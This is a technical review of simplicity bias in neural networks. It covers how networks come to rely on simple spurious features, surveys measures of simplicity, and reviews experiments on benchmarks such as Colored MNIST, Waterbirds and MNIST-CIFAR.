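# Simplicity bias as a cause of spurious-feature reliance and fragility in neural networks

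## What simplicity bias is and how it could cause failures

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions, and so to rely on features that need only simple functions. A feature here is any property of the input that can be used to predict the label, such as an object's colour or shape. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the risk with a classifier that has to tell white swans from bears. A rule based only on colour is close to linear and gets most pictures right, but it fails on polar bears. A rule based on shape needs a more complicated function and would get almost everything right. If the classifier learns the colour rule, it will score well on a test set with few polar bears and badly on one with many. This example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often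 real networks behave this way.

Researchers first invoked simplicity bias to explain why large neural networks generalize, meaning that they predict well on examples outside the training set. This ability is puzzling because such networks can fit even randomly labelled data. A built-in preference for simple functions would help explain it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) credits Shah and colleagues as the first to focus on the harm the same preference might do.

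### Training, features and failure

Networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the training loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this on a small random batch of examples at a time. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Minimizing the average loss over the training set is called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

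That average does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. A core feature defines the task and keeps predicting the label when the data change. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photo of a car on a highway, where the body of the car is a robust cue for "car" and the highway is a spurious one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes predictivity from availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input, regardless of how predictive it is.

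Simplicity bias could cause two kinds of failure. The first is poor performance under distribution shift, when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Performance on such data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. The second is vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make the prediction wrong. This vulnerability depends on the margin, which Shah and colleagues define as the smallest distance from any example to the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes.

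### What counts as simple

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If one class lies left of zero and the other right of it, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along an axis, the boundary needs four pieces.

Other researchers measure simplicity by how fast the function varies. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, decompose a network's function into waves and treat low frequencies as simple. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, and the network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high ones had larger amplitudes. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, use total variation,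 which is easier to compute. They draw a straight line between two training inputs, add up how far the output $f$ moves up and down along it, $\int |f'(x)|\,dx$, and average over many pairs. On their models, total variation correlates closely with a frequency-based measure.

A third approach counts bits. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the cost of describing a dataset's labels with a predictor $p$ as

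$$L(p) + \sum_{(x,y)} -\log_2 p(y \mid x),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the description of the predictor itself and the sum is the cost of the labels once the predictor is known. A simple predictor is one with small $L(p)$.

Finally, one can measure a feature's simplicity by how easily a network extracts it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran images of coloured, textured shapes through networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier to decode each feature from the activations. Colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture, in both architectures they tried. For non-image inputs, they ranked features by the smallest network that could extract them. The easy feature needed one linear layer, while one that required an exclusive-or (XOR) needed several layers.

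These measures can disagree even with a single input variable. For $x$ between 0 and 1, one rule could divide the interval into twenty equal stripes with alternating labels. Another could give label 1 to values from 0.31847 to 0.31962 and label 0 to everything else.

| Measure | Twenty equal stripes | One thin stripe | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary points (linear pieces) | 19 | 2 | thin stripe |
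| Total variation from 0 to 1 | 19 | 2 | thin stripe |
| Where most of the variation lies | at 10 cycles | above 200 cycles | twenty stripes |
| Bits for the rule's numbers | about 5 | about 33 | twenty stripes |

Decodability gives a ranking only once the architecture and the encoding of $x$ are fixed. If $x$ is encoded as its stripe number in binary, the last digit alone gives the label under the twenty-stripe rule, so a linear decoder can recover the label. That encoding also reduces the number of linear pieces from nineteen to one. Frequency also depends on the form of the data. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a more intricately curved surface.

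Measures of simplicity may disagree less in practice than in an example built to make them disagree. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that several complexity measures correlate well on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes the various notions of simplicity as inequivalent but finds a common theme, that practical networks realize functions far simpler than their architectures permit. That theme concerns whole functions, whereas the claim that simplicity bias causes failures requires ranking features by simplicity, such as background against bird or texture against shape. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the field has no general and rigorous definition of a feature. They say this is why earlier demonstrations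 used partly synthetic images, where the experimenter decides what the features are.

Choosing a measure of simplicity involves a trade-off between prediction and explanation. How easily a feature can be decoded from an untrained network probably best predicts whether the trained network will use it, because this measure already takes the architecture into account. For the same reason, it explains less, because saying that a network uses the features that are easy for it to use nearly restates the preference. By contrast, the claim that networks prefer features with fewer linear pieces or bits could turn out to be false.

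### The causal claim, taken apart

Simplicity bias explains the failures only if four conditions hold. Training must prefer simple features. Spurious features must be simpler than core ones often enough to matter. The preference for simple features must crowd out the core feature. Finally, this crowding out must cause the errors under distribution shift and small perturbations. Any of the first three conditions could hold without the next.

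Researchers can test whether training prefers simple features by constructing data in which two features predict the label equally well and differ only in complexity, then checking which one the network's predictions follow. The features must be equally predictive because even an unbiased learner should rely more on the better predictor. Where predictivity differs, or the features are correlated, Hermann and colleagues compute how much a statistically optimal classifier would rely on the shortcut and count only the excess as bias. The bias may also come from the architecture rather than from training. Teney and colleagues note that many people attribute it to SGD, although work on untrained networks can explain it by architecture alone. *Neural Redshift* (2024) makes that case by evaluating networks with random weights on a grid of inputs and finding that an overwhelming fraction of the possible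 weight settings gives simple functions. If architecture is the cause, changing the optimizer should matter less than changing the architecture.

The premise that spurious features are simpler is the easiest to assume without noticing. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues present it as an observation in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), writing that spurious correlations are often simpler to detect than the phenomenon of interest, as a large green texture is simpler than a cow. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) instead builds it into the definition of a shortcut, which is a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. In one of its examples, the intended rule checks whether two nodes in a graph lie on the same cycle, exactly half the cycle's length apart. The shortcut checks only whether the nodes are connected, which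 gives the same answer on all the training graphs. This definition is clear and useful, but it makes the premise true by stipulation and leaves open how many real failures fit it. Testing the premise on natural data would require choosing a measure of complexity and applying it to both core and spurious features before looking at what networks do.

Whether simplicity bias helps or hurts could well vary from dataset to dataset. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a comparison of optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), starts by defining spurious features as the simpler ones. Its experiment adds a spurious pixel to images of handwritten digits. SGD's simplicity bias helped when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but hurt when the pixel was bright.

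A simple feature can crowd out the core feature to different degrees. In the extreme form, which Shah and colleagues report on their constructed datasets, the network relies exclusively on the simplest feature. In a weaker form, the core feature would still have some influence, but too little. An experimenter can tell these apart by shuffling the core feature among the test examples and checking whether the predictions change. The experimenter must also check that the same network can learn the core feature when the simple one is missing, since otherwise the network may neglect it only because it is hard to learn. A change in predictions alone cannot establish whether an unused feature is absent from the network or merely ignored by its output. Hermann and Lampinen found that unused features were partly suppressed but, in many cases, still partly decodable.

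Breaking the link between the spurious feature and the label at test time will show that a network relied on that feature, but not why. Better evidence that crowding out causes failures would come from holding the data fixed, weakening the preference for simplicity, and checking whether errors under shift decline. Failures in settings where the spurious feature is no simpler than the core one would count against this explanation, because something else must be able to cause them.

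Simplicity bias could make a network vulnerable to small perturbations by reducing its margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. Suppose two features each take the value $+\gamma$ for one class and $-\gamma$ for the other. A boundary that uses only one of them is at distance $\gamma$ from the examples, while a boundary that uses their sum is at distance $\sqrt{2}\,\gamma$. With $d$ such features, the distance grows to $\sqrt{d}\,\gamma$. A network that ignores all but one feature therefore has a smaller margin, so a smaller perturbation can change its prediction. Whether this explains the adversarial examples of ordinary image classifiers is a separate question. Shah and colleagues write that extreme simplicity bias "could" explain both kinds of fragility, and they conjecture, without claiming to have shown, that their conclusions extend beyond the datasets they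 built.

### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from three image datasets, and they differ in ways that affect what a failure on them can prove.

Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other. A quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, so a classifier that identified every digit correctly would score only 75%. Each image is then coloured red or green. Colour disagrees with the final label in 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test set. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports 25,000 images in each training set and 10,000 in the test set. A rule that used colour alone would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. A network trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored 87.4% in training and 17.1%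 in the test, while one trained on only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test.

That failure is severe, but it is weak evidence for simplicity bias. Colour was deliberately made the more predictive feature in training, so any method that minimizes training error should use it, whether or not the method favours simple functions.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, for the task of recognizing blond hair, with gender as the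 spurious attribute. The group sizes below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
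| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Majority groups are those in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the rest are minority groups. Models are usually scored by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where it is lowest. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a common image network, by ERM until it fitted nearly every training image, including those in minority groups. On Waterbirds, its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

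Waterbirds and CelebA are rather different problems, though they look alike in such a table of results. In Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right label for 95% of the training images. In CelebA, gender alone is nearly useless for predicting hair colour. Most women in the data are not blond either, so the best guess is "not blond" for everyone, whether or not the gender is known, and it is right 85% of the time. Non-blond women are formally a minority group, even though they are the largest group. It is also far from clear that gender is a simpler feature than hair colour, since colour was the feature that Hermann and Lampinen could decode most easily from an untrained network.

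## Experiments with features that predict equally well

In Colored MNIST, colour is the better predictor of the training labels. Shah and colleagues instead built datasets in which a simple feature and one or more complex features each predict the label perfectly, so an unbiased learner could use any of them or combine them all.

### Slabs, digits and vehicles

The synthetic datasets use three kinds of one-dimensional block. In the linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a threshold at zero separates them. The noisy linear block is the same except that a fraction $p$ of the examples, 10% by default, fall at random between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever their label. A classifier that uses only this coordinate has to guess on those examples, so its accuracy is at most $1 - p/2$, or 95% by default. In a $k$-slab block, the classes alternate in $k$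 separate bands along the axis, and a perfect boundary needs $k-1$ pieces.

Each dataset combines 50 such blocks by default. LMS-5 ("linear and multiple 5-slabs") has one linear coordinate and 49 5-slab coordinates. MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab coordinate and 49 7-slab coordinates, so even its simplest feature is nonlinear. MS-5 has only 5-slabs. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so no input to the network corresponds to a single feature.

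The gap between opposite classes is 0.2 in every noiseless block, so a boundary that uses one coordinate has the same margin whichever coordinate it uses. Shah and colleagues also chose how many examples fall in the outermost bands so that the two classes have equal variance. The classes have the same mean because the bands are symmetric around zero. Since the mean and variance of a slab coordinate don't help predict the label, slabs are probably harder to learn than one would expect from the number of boundary pieces.

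MNIST-CIFAR applies the same design to images. Each image is an MNIST digit stacked on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One class pairs zeros with automobiles, and the other pairs ones with trucks. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The digit corresponds to the linear coordinate and the photograph to the slabs, but only by analogy, since nobody has counted the linear pieces needed to classify either half. *Sometimes less is more* notes that this measure is hard to apply outside toy datasets.

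### Shuffling one feature at a time

To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replace one feature (or a set of features) in each test example with the value from another, randomly drawn example. The label and the other features stay as they were. The shuffled feature keeps its overall distribution but no longer predicts the label. They then measure three things:

- Randomized accuracy is the network's accuracy on the altered examples.
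- Randomized AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the network's scores separate positives from negatives. With two equally common classes, 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.
- The logits are the raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

The logits matter because a complex feature might change them slightly without changing any prediction. Such a change would not affect accuracy, and it might not affect AUC either.

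| Dataset | Simplest feature | Complex features | AUC with simplest feature shuffled | AUC with all complex features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | linear coordinate | 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, three class pairings | digit | photograph | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

The synthetic experiments tested fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks with one or two layers. In every case, shuffling the simplest feature reduced the network to chance, while shuffling all the others didn't affect its performance. The distribution of logits also stayed essentially the same when the complex features were randomized. Increasing the number of complex features didn't change this. With 249 complex features and one simple feature, a fully connected network 2,000 units wide still had an AUC of 1.0 when all 249 were shuffled and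 0.5 when the simple one was.

On MNIST-CIFAR, four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. Yet GoogLeNet can tell automobiles from trucks with 95.4% accuracy using the photographs alone. The digits allow nearly perfect accuracy, so the two halves are not quite equally useful in practice. This difference could justify giving the digit more weight, but it doesn't explain why the photograph has no influence at all.

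When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate and kept the number of examples the same, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. The networks therefore had enough capacity and data to use the complex features, and failed to do so only when a simpler one was available.

### Changing the training procedure

Shah and colleagues tried four activation functions with each of three optimizers (SGD, Adam and RMSProp). They also varied dropout (randomly switching off units during training), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the scale of the initial weights. The networks still relied only on the simplest feature. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer.

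The finding about Adam has not held in every similar setting. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on overlapping Gaussian clusters instead of slabs. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used one coordinate, while Adam learned a bent boundary that used both.

Several differences between the datasets could explain the disagreement. In LMS-5, the linear coordinate alone gives perfect accuracy, but the Gaussian clusters overlap, so using the second coordinate as well reduces the error. The rotation may also matter, because Adam rescales the update for each weight separately, which can strengthen a weak signal if that signal has its own input. Vasudeva and colleagues gave each feature its own input, whereas Shah and colleagues mixed the features across inputs by rotating the data. Repeating the Gaussian experiment with rotated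 data would help settle whether the rotation matters.

Changing the initial weights did make a difference in the original experiments. Shah and colleagues blended the weights of a random network with those of a network already trained to use 7-slabs, then trained the result on data that also contained a linear coordinate. When the trained weights made up less than half of the blend, the final network used only the linear coordinate. With a larger share, it still relied on the slabs, though much less than it had at the start. Even a network that started entirely from the slab-trained weights also learned to use the linear coordinate.

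This is the closest the paper comes to testing pretraining, and it suggests that earlier learning can partly protect a complex feature. The case is favourable, however, because the earlier training used exactly the features that the network later needed, which ordinary pretraining does not guarantee.

### When the simple feature predicts less well

In the experiments so far, the simple feature predicted as well as any other, so ignoring the rest did not reduce accuracy on the original distribution. Shah and colleagues next replaced the linear coordinate with the noisy one, which alone allows 95% accuracy, and kept 49 7-slab coordinates that each allow 100%. They trained six fully connected networks and searched 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each. The best versions scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test set. Shuffling the noisy coordinate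 reduced their accuracy to about 50%.

The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the noisy coordinate alone allows. They must have fitted many of the ambiguous training examples in a way that did not generalize, although any of the 49 slabs would have classified all of them correctly. Here simplicity bias reduced accuracy even without a change in the data distribution.

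The argument that sample size played no part in this is incomplete. Once a network has fitted the noisy coordinate, most of the remaining loss comes from the ambiguous 10% of examples, about 4,000 out of 40,000. In the check that networks can learn the slabs, they trained on all 40,000 examples, so the result doesn't show whether 4,000 are enough.

*Sometimes less is more* gives some evidence that the amount of data matters. Its features are parities, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer bit strings make the subset harder to find. With 8,000 training examples, a small fully connected network and a small transformer could each learn a single parity over 16 bits. The paper then combined one perfectly predictive parity with five shorter ones that predicted the label correctly only 60% of the time. Both networks struggled to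 use the perfect feature once it reached 10 bits, or 14 when the weak features had only two bits each, though they still fitted about 99.9% of the training data. Some of this difficulty may come from the extra input bits rather than from a preference for the weak features.

When the networks received fresh examples at every step, the fully connected one improved in every case, so lack of data was part of its problem. The transformer often did worse, but the weak features can't be the only cause, because in a shorter run on fresh examples it also failed to learn a single parity longer than 10 bits.

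Noise in the inputs can produce a similar failure in transformers. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings with some corrupted bits and tested whether they had learned the rule for clean strings. The transformers succeeded on a selection of parity and majority rules, where LSTMs (an older kind of sequence network) failed even with modest noise. But the transformers typically failed on random rules that depended on only a few bits. Peters and colleagues attribute this failure to transformers preferring simple functions and to the best predictor for corrupted strings often being simpler than the true rule. The second cause would mislead an unbiased learner too, so this is weaker evidence for simplicity bias than the slab experiment.

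### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. If independently trained networks used different features, averaging their predictions could compensate for each network's reliance on only a few. Shah and colleagues tested this on two datasets, with training sets small enough that individual networks scored about 75% on test data.

On MS-5, where every feature is equally simple, the networks used different coordinates because they started from different random weights. Ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by roughly 15% and 20%. The other dataset had many 7-slabs and one linear coordinate, with the noise on the linear coordinate raised to 50% so that it could support only 75% accuracy by itself. Every network used that coordinate and made mistakes on the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%.

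Different random starting weights can therefore lead the networks in an ensemble to use different, equally simple features, but no network used the more complex ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles may likewise help in practice by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it on natural images.

### Replications with digits and photographs

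Two works from 2026 repeat the MNIST-CIFAR result. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports accuracies of 48.05% and 47.95% for its two models when the digits are random, and 99.85% and 99.90% when the photographs are random. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used a harsher test on a four-layer fully connected network, giving every test image a digit from the wrong class instead of shuffling the digits. A network that uses only digits should score 50% under shuffling, because about half the images still get a digit from the right class, and zero when every digit is wrong. In Yunis's test, the error rose to nearly 100%. Swapping the photographs changed nothing. Muon, a newer optimizer that gives relatively more weight to less prominent directions in the gradient, did not help.

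Yunis also checked in another way that the photographs were learnable. He trained a series of networks on the same images and barred each from using the main weight directions of its predecessors. The later networks learned to use the photographs, and swapping the photographs then produced error rates above 60%. Shah and colleagues had shown that networks learn the complex feature once the simple one is removed from the data. Yunis instead left the digits in the images and made them harder for the network to use.

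*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) extends the dataset by pairing all ten digits with all ten kinds of photograph, and tests reliance by averaging out one half. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) uses the two-class version to study networks that learn representations without labels.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) reports a less extreme result from a ten-class experiment. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on matched pairs of digits and photographs, then fitted a linear classifier to its last-layer activations on randomly matched pairs. The classifier recovered the digit about 99% of the time, but the photograph's class at most about 45% of the time. The same network trained on photographs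 alone reaches around 90%. The network trained on pairs had clearly learned less about the photographs, though 45% is still well above the 10% expected from guessing.

None of these experiments tests whether spurious features tend to be simpler than core ones. In MNIST-CIFAR, the experimenter decides which half is the core feature by choosing which half to randomize at test time. The network fails if the digits are randomized, but the same network appears almost perfectly robust if the photographs are randomized instead. The dataset can show that a network relies on a simple feature instead of a complex one, but the harm comes from the experimenter's choice to make the simple feature unreliable.

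### Features of the same object

MNIST-CIFAR also makes it unusually easy to ignore the complex feature, because a network only has to disregard half of the pixels, whereas the colour and shape of a real object occupy the same pixels. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, using images of single coloured shapes on a black background. In training, the object's colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so each determined the label. At test time they broke these links and scored the predictions against each feature. With three classes, a network that used only colour would score 100% when colour defined the right answer and 33.3% when any other feature did.

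A fully connected network and a vision transformer matched that pattern almost exactly. A 20-layer ResNet also strongly preferred colour but picked up some size, shape and orientation. Extreme simplicity bias can therefore occur in transformers and without separate blocks, but its strength depends on the architecture. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the set of predictive features, the networks preferred size. They also estimated the length of each feature's shortest description and found that networks tended to prefer features with shorter descriptions.

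The pattern was weaker on photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well in training. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no feature dominated as colour had. The three features didn't fully explain the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where all three indicated the same label, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled. An experimenter who balances the known features in natural images may therefore still miss the one that is easiest for the network to learn.

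## Experiments that trade predictive power against ease of extraction

Making two features equally predictive gives a clean test, but features in ordinary datasets seldom predict the label equally well. For example, the background might indicate the correct label in 85% of training images and the object in 90%. A network that uses the background is not necessarily biased, because two imperfect cues together usually predict better than one. A fair test compares the network with a classifier that combines the two cues optimally.

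### What an unbiased classifier would do

To make this comparison, Hermann and colleagues describe each example by two numbers, a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$. For an example with label $y = \pm 1$, these follow a joint Gaussian distribution with means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$, variance 1 and correlation $\sigma$. The sign of each value predicts the label, and is correct more often when the corresponding $\mu$ is larger. In the main experiments, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and $\sigma$ is 0.6.

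The best possible classifier for such data takes the sign of a weighted sum of the two values, with weights in the ratio

$$w_s : w_c = (\mu_s - \sigma\mu_c) : (\mu_c - \sigma\mu_s).$$

If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, then $\mu_s \approx 1.04$ and $\mu_c \approx 1.28$, so the shortcut gets about 40% as much weight as the core feature. This classifier is right 90.7% of the time, slightly more often than the core feature alone. If the shortcut's link to the label reverses at test time and nothing else changes, the classifier's accuracy falls to about 75%. A network could therefore do much worse under distribution shift just by making the best use of its training data, without any preference for simplicity.

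To isolate the excess, Hermann and colleagues test each trained network on 900 points spread evenly over the possible values of $z_s$ and $z_c$. With predictions $\hat y_i$ coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the network's reliance on the shortcut is

$$R = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat y_i \,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat y_i \,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|.$$

$R$ is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's $R$ minus the optimal classifier's $R$.

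A positive bias doesn't always mean that the network relies mainly on the shortcut. It does when both features are equally predictive, because the optimal $R$ is then 0. But when the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal $R$ is about −0.67, so the bias has to exceed about 0.67 before the shortcut has more influence than the core feature.

### Amplification and nesting

Networks in these experiments receive a vector of 100 inputs, made by multiplying each of the two feature values by its own random direction and adding the results. Hermann and colleagues vary availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies one feature's contribution by a constant. This leaves the optimal classifier's decisions unchanged, because a classifier can compensate for a larger input with a smaller weight. Nesting passes a feature through a random network before the sum, so a model has to undo more layers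 to recover it.

The standard network had eight layers of 128 units and trained on 3,200 examples. When both features were equally predictive, it relied more on the amplified one. It also relied too much on some less predictive shortcuts, including one with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplitude. Hermann and colleagues conclude that a network can even rely more on a shortcut than on a more predictive core feature if the shortcut is available enough. In a separate experiment with equal amplitudes, networks relied more on a shallowly nested feature than on a deeply nested one.

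With the 64-fold amplification, deeper networks showed more bias. Linear networks showed little, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The paper's kernel analysis also predicts this contrast. The linear result is expected because Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error, and the linear function that minimizes squared error on two balanced classes makes the same decisions as their optimal classifier. A linear network should therefore reach the unbiased solution if it trains for long enough, however much one feature is amplified.

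They then turned the two values into the colours of a circle and a square in an image. The circle was the shortcut, and its area ranged from one to five times a base size of 400 pixels. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. At four times the base size, the bias appeared even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

### Easy features against more reliable ones

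Hermann and Lampinen had earlier tested the same trade-off with features that differ in complexity rather than amplitude. Each input had 32 bits, half carrying the linear feature and half carrying the XOR feature. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the reliability of the linear feature varied from 50% to 100%.

As long as the linear feature is less than 90% reliable, the XOR feature is right more often when the two disagree. An optimal classifier would therefore always follow the XOR feature, and any reliance on the linear feature counts as bias. A five-layer network trained on 256 examples did rely on the XOR feature when the linear feature was close to chance, which shows that the network could learn the XOR feature from that much data. Once the linear feature was 80% reliable, though, the network preferred the linear feature.

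Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features always varied together, then measured how well a linear classifier could decode each feature. Colour was the easiest to decode and texture the hardest, the same order as in untrained networks, which links the trained networks' preference to what was decodable before training. The less decodable feature in a pair sometimes became harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

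Scimeca and colleagues estimated the length of each feature's shortest description by training ResNets of different widths on one feature at a time and recording how many parameters a network needed to get below 1% training error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the largest number they tried. Their ResNet's preferences followed the same order.

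Some researchers argue that networks rely on simple features because more settings of the weights implement them. To test this, they took networks that each relied on one feature, added random noise to the weights and retrained them on data where all the features predicted the same label. Networks that relied on colour returned to it even after large perturbations, while those that relied on other features drifted towards colour as the noise increased. However, reliance on shape survived more noise than reliance on size, although networks rely on size more readily than on shape.

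The parameter count depends on the architecture as well as the feature, because convolutional networks extract some features more easily than others. It may therefore measure how easily a ResNet extracts a feature as much as how simple the feature is in general. But the fully connected network and the vision transformer also relied on colour, so the preference isn't specific to convolutional networks.

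### Varying complexity and predictivity separately

With bit strings, an experimenter can precisely set both a feature's predictive power and how hard it is to extract. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used parities as features, so a feature that involves more bits is harder to learn. The label is the parity of $c$ core bits. The parity of $s$ other bits, with $s < c$, agrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. They trained a two-layer network on fresh examples throughout, so a shortage of data cannot explain the results.

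The network took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious one was simpler or agreed with the label more often. Agreement had little effect up to a threshold, but above it the training time rose sharply. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning.

An analysis of the first gradient step helps explain why complexity matters so much. Up to constant factors, Qiu and colleagues' formulas imply that the signal for the spurious bits exceeds the signal for the core bits by

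$$(2\lambda - 1)\, n^{(c-s)/2},$$

where $n$ is the total number of input bits. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 1 only doubles this ratio, whereas removing two bits from the spurious parity multiplies it by $n$. A small difference in complexity can therefore outweigh a large difference in predictivity, at least for parities and at the start of training.

With unlimited data, the bias delayed learning of the core feature, but the network eventually learned it perfectly, even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time. When data was limited, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

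The size of the bias also depends on how the network is trained. Vasudeva and colleagues used the same kind of data with staircase functions, in which learning the simpler terms helps the network learn the more complex ones. Networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple spurious feature, while those trained with Adam made more use of the core feature. In *Sometimes less is more*, transformers did better than fully connected networks with features that often gave the wrong label, but worse with highly complex ones. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate architecture. Still, it suggests that a feature's availability depends on the learner as well as the data.

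*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varies the predictive power of texture by changing how often it matches a digit's class, then tests classifiers on images where texture and shape conflict. In one of its analyses, accuracy was 55.1% when the texture matched 10% of the time, 37.5% at 75%, and 0.5% at 100%. With ten classes, a 10% match rate is chance, so the errors at that level probably come from difficulty recognizing the shape rather than from a learned preference for texture. Among the properties of the networks' representations, the best predictor of accuracy was how easily a linear classifier could decode shape.

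Marty and colleagues use a more flexible design based on Colored MNIST. They independently set the reliability of the digit's shape, its colour and a watermark, and make the watermark more complex by increasing the number of patterns a network has to memorize. In their experiments, the amount of data also affects which feature the network uses.

### Amplitude and size are not complexity

Not all of these results are clear evidence of simplicity bias, because several involve features that are no simpler than their rivals. Multiplying a feature by 64 doesn't change the number of linear pieces in its decision boundary. It doesn't change the total variation between two examples either, since the classifier's output goes up and down just as often along the line between them. Of the measures discussed earlier, amplification most clearly affects frequency, because it stretches the function along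 one direction so that slower waves can represent it. An amplified feature is simpler in that sense, but people usually mean something else when they call colour simpler than shape.

Redundancy works in much the same way. Copying one value into $m$ inputs amplifies it by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ along the direction in which the copies vary together. A larger object repeats its colour over more pixels, which strengthens the signal without simplifying the rule for using it.

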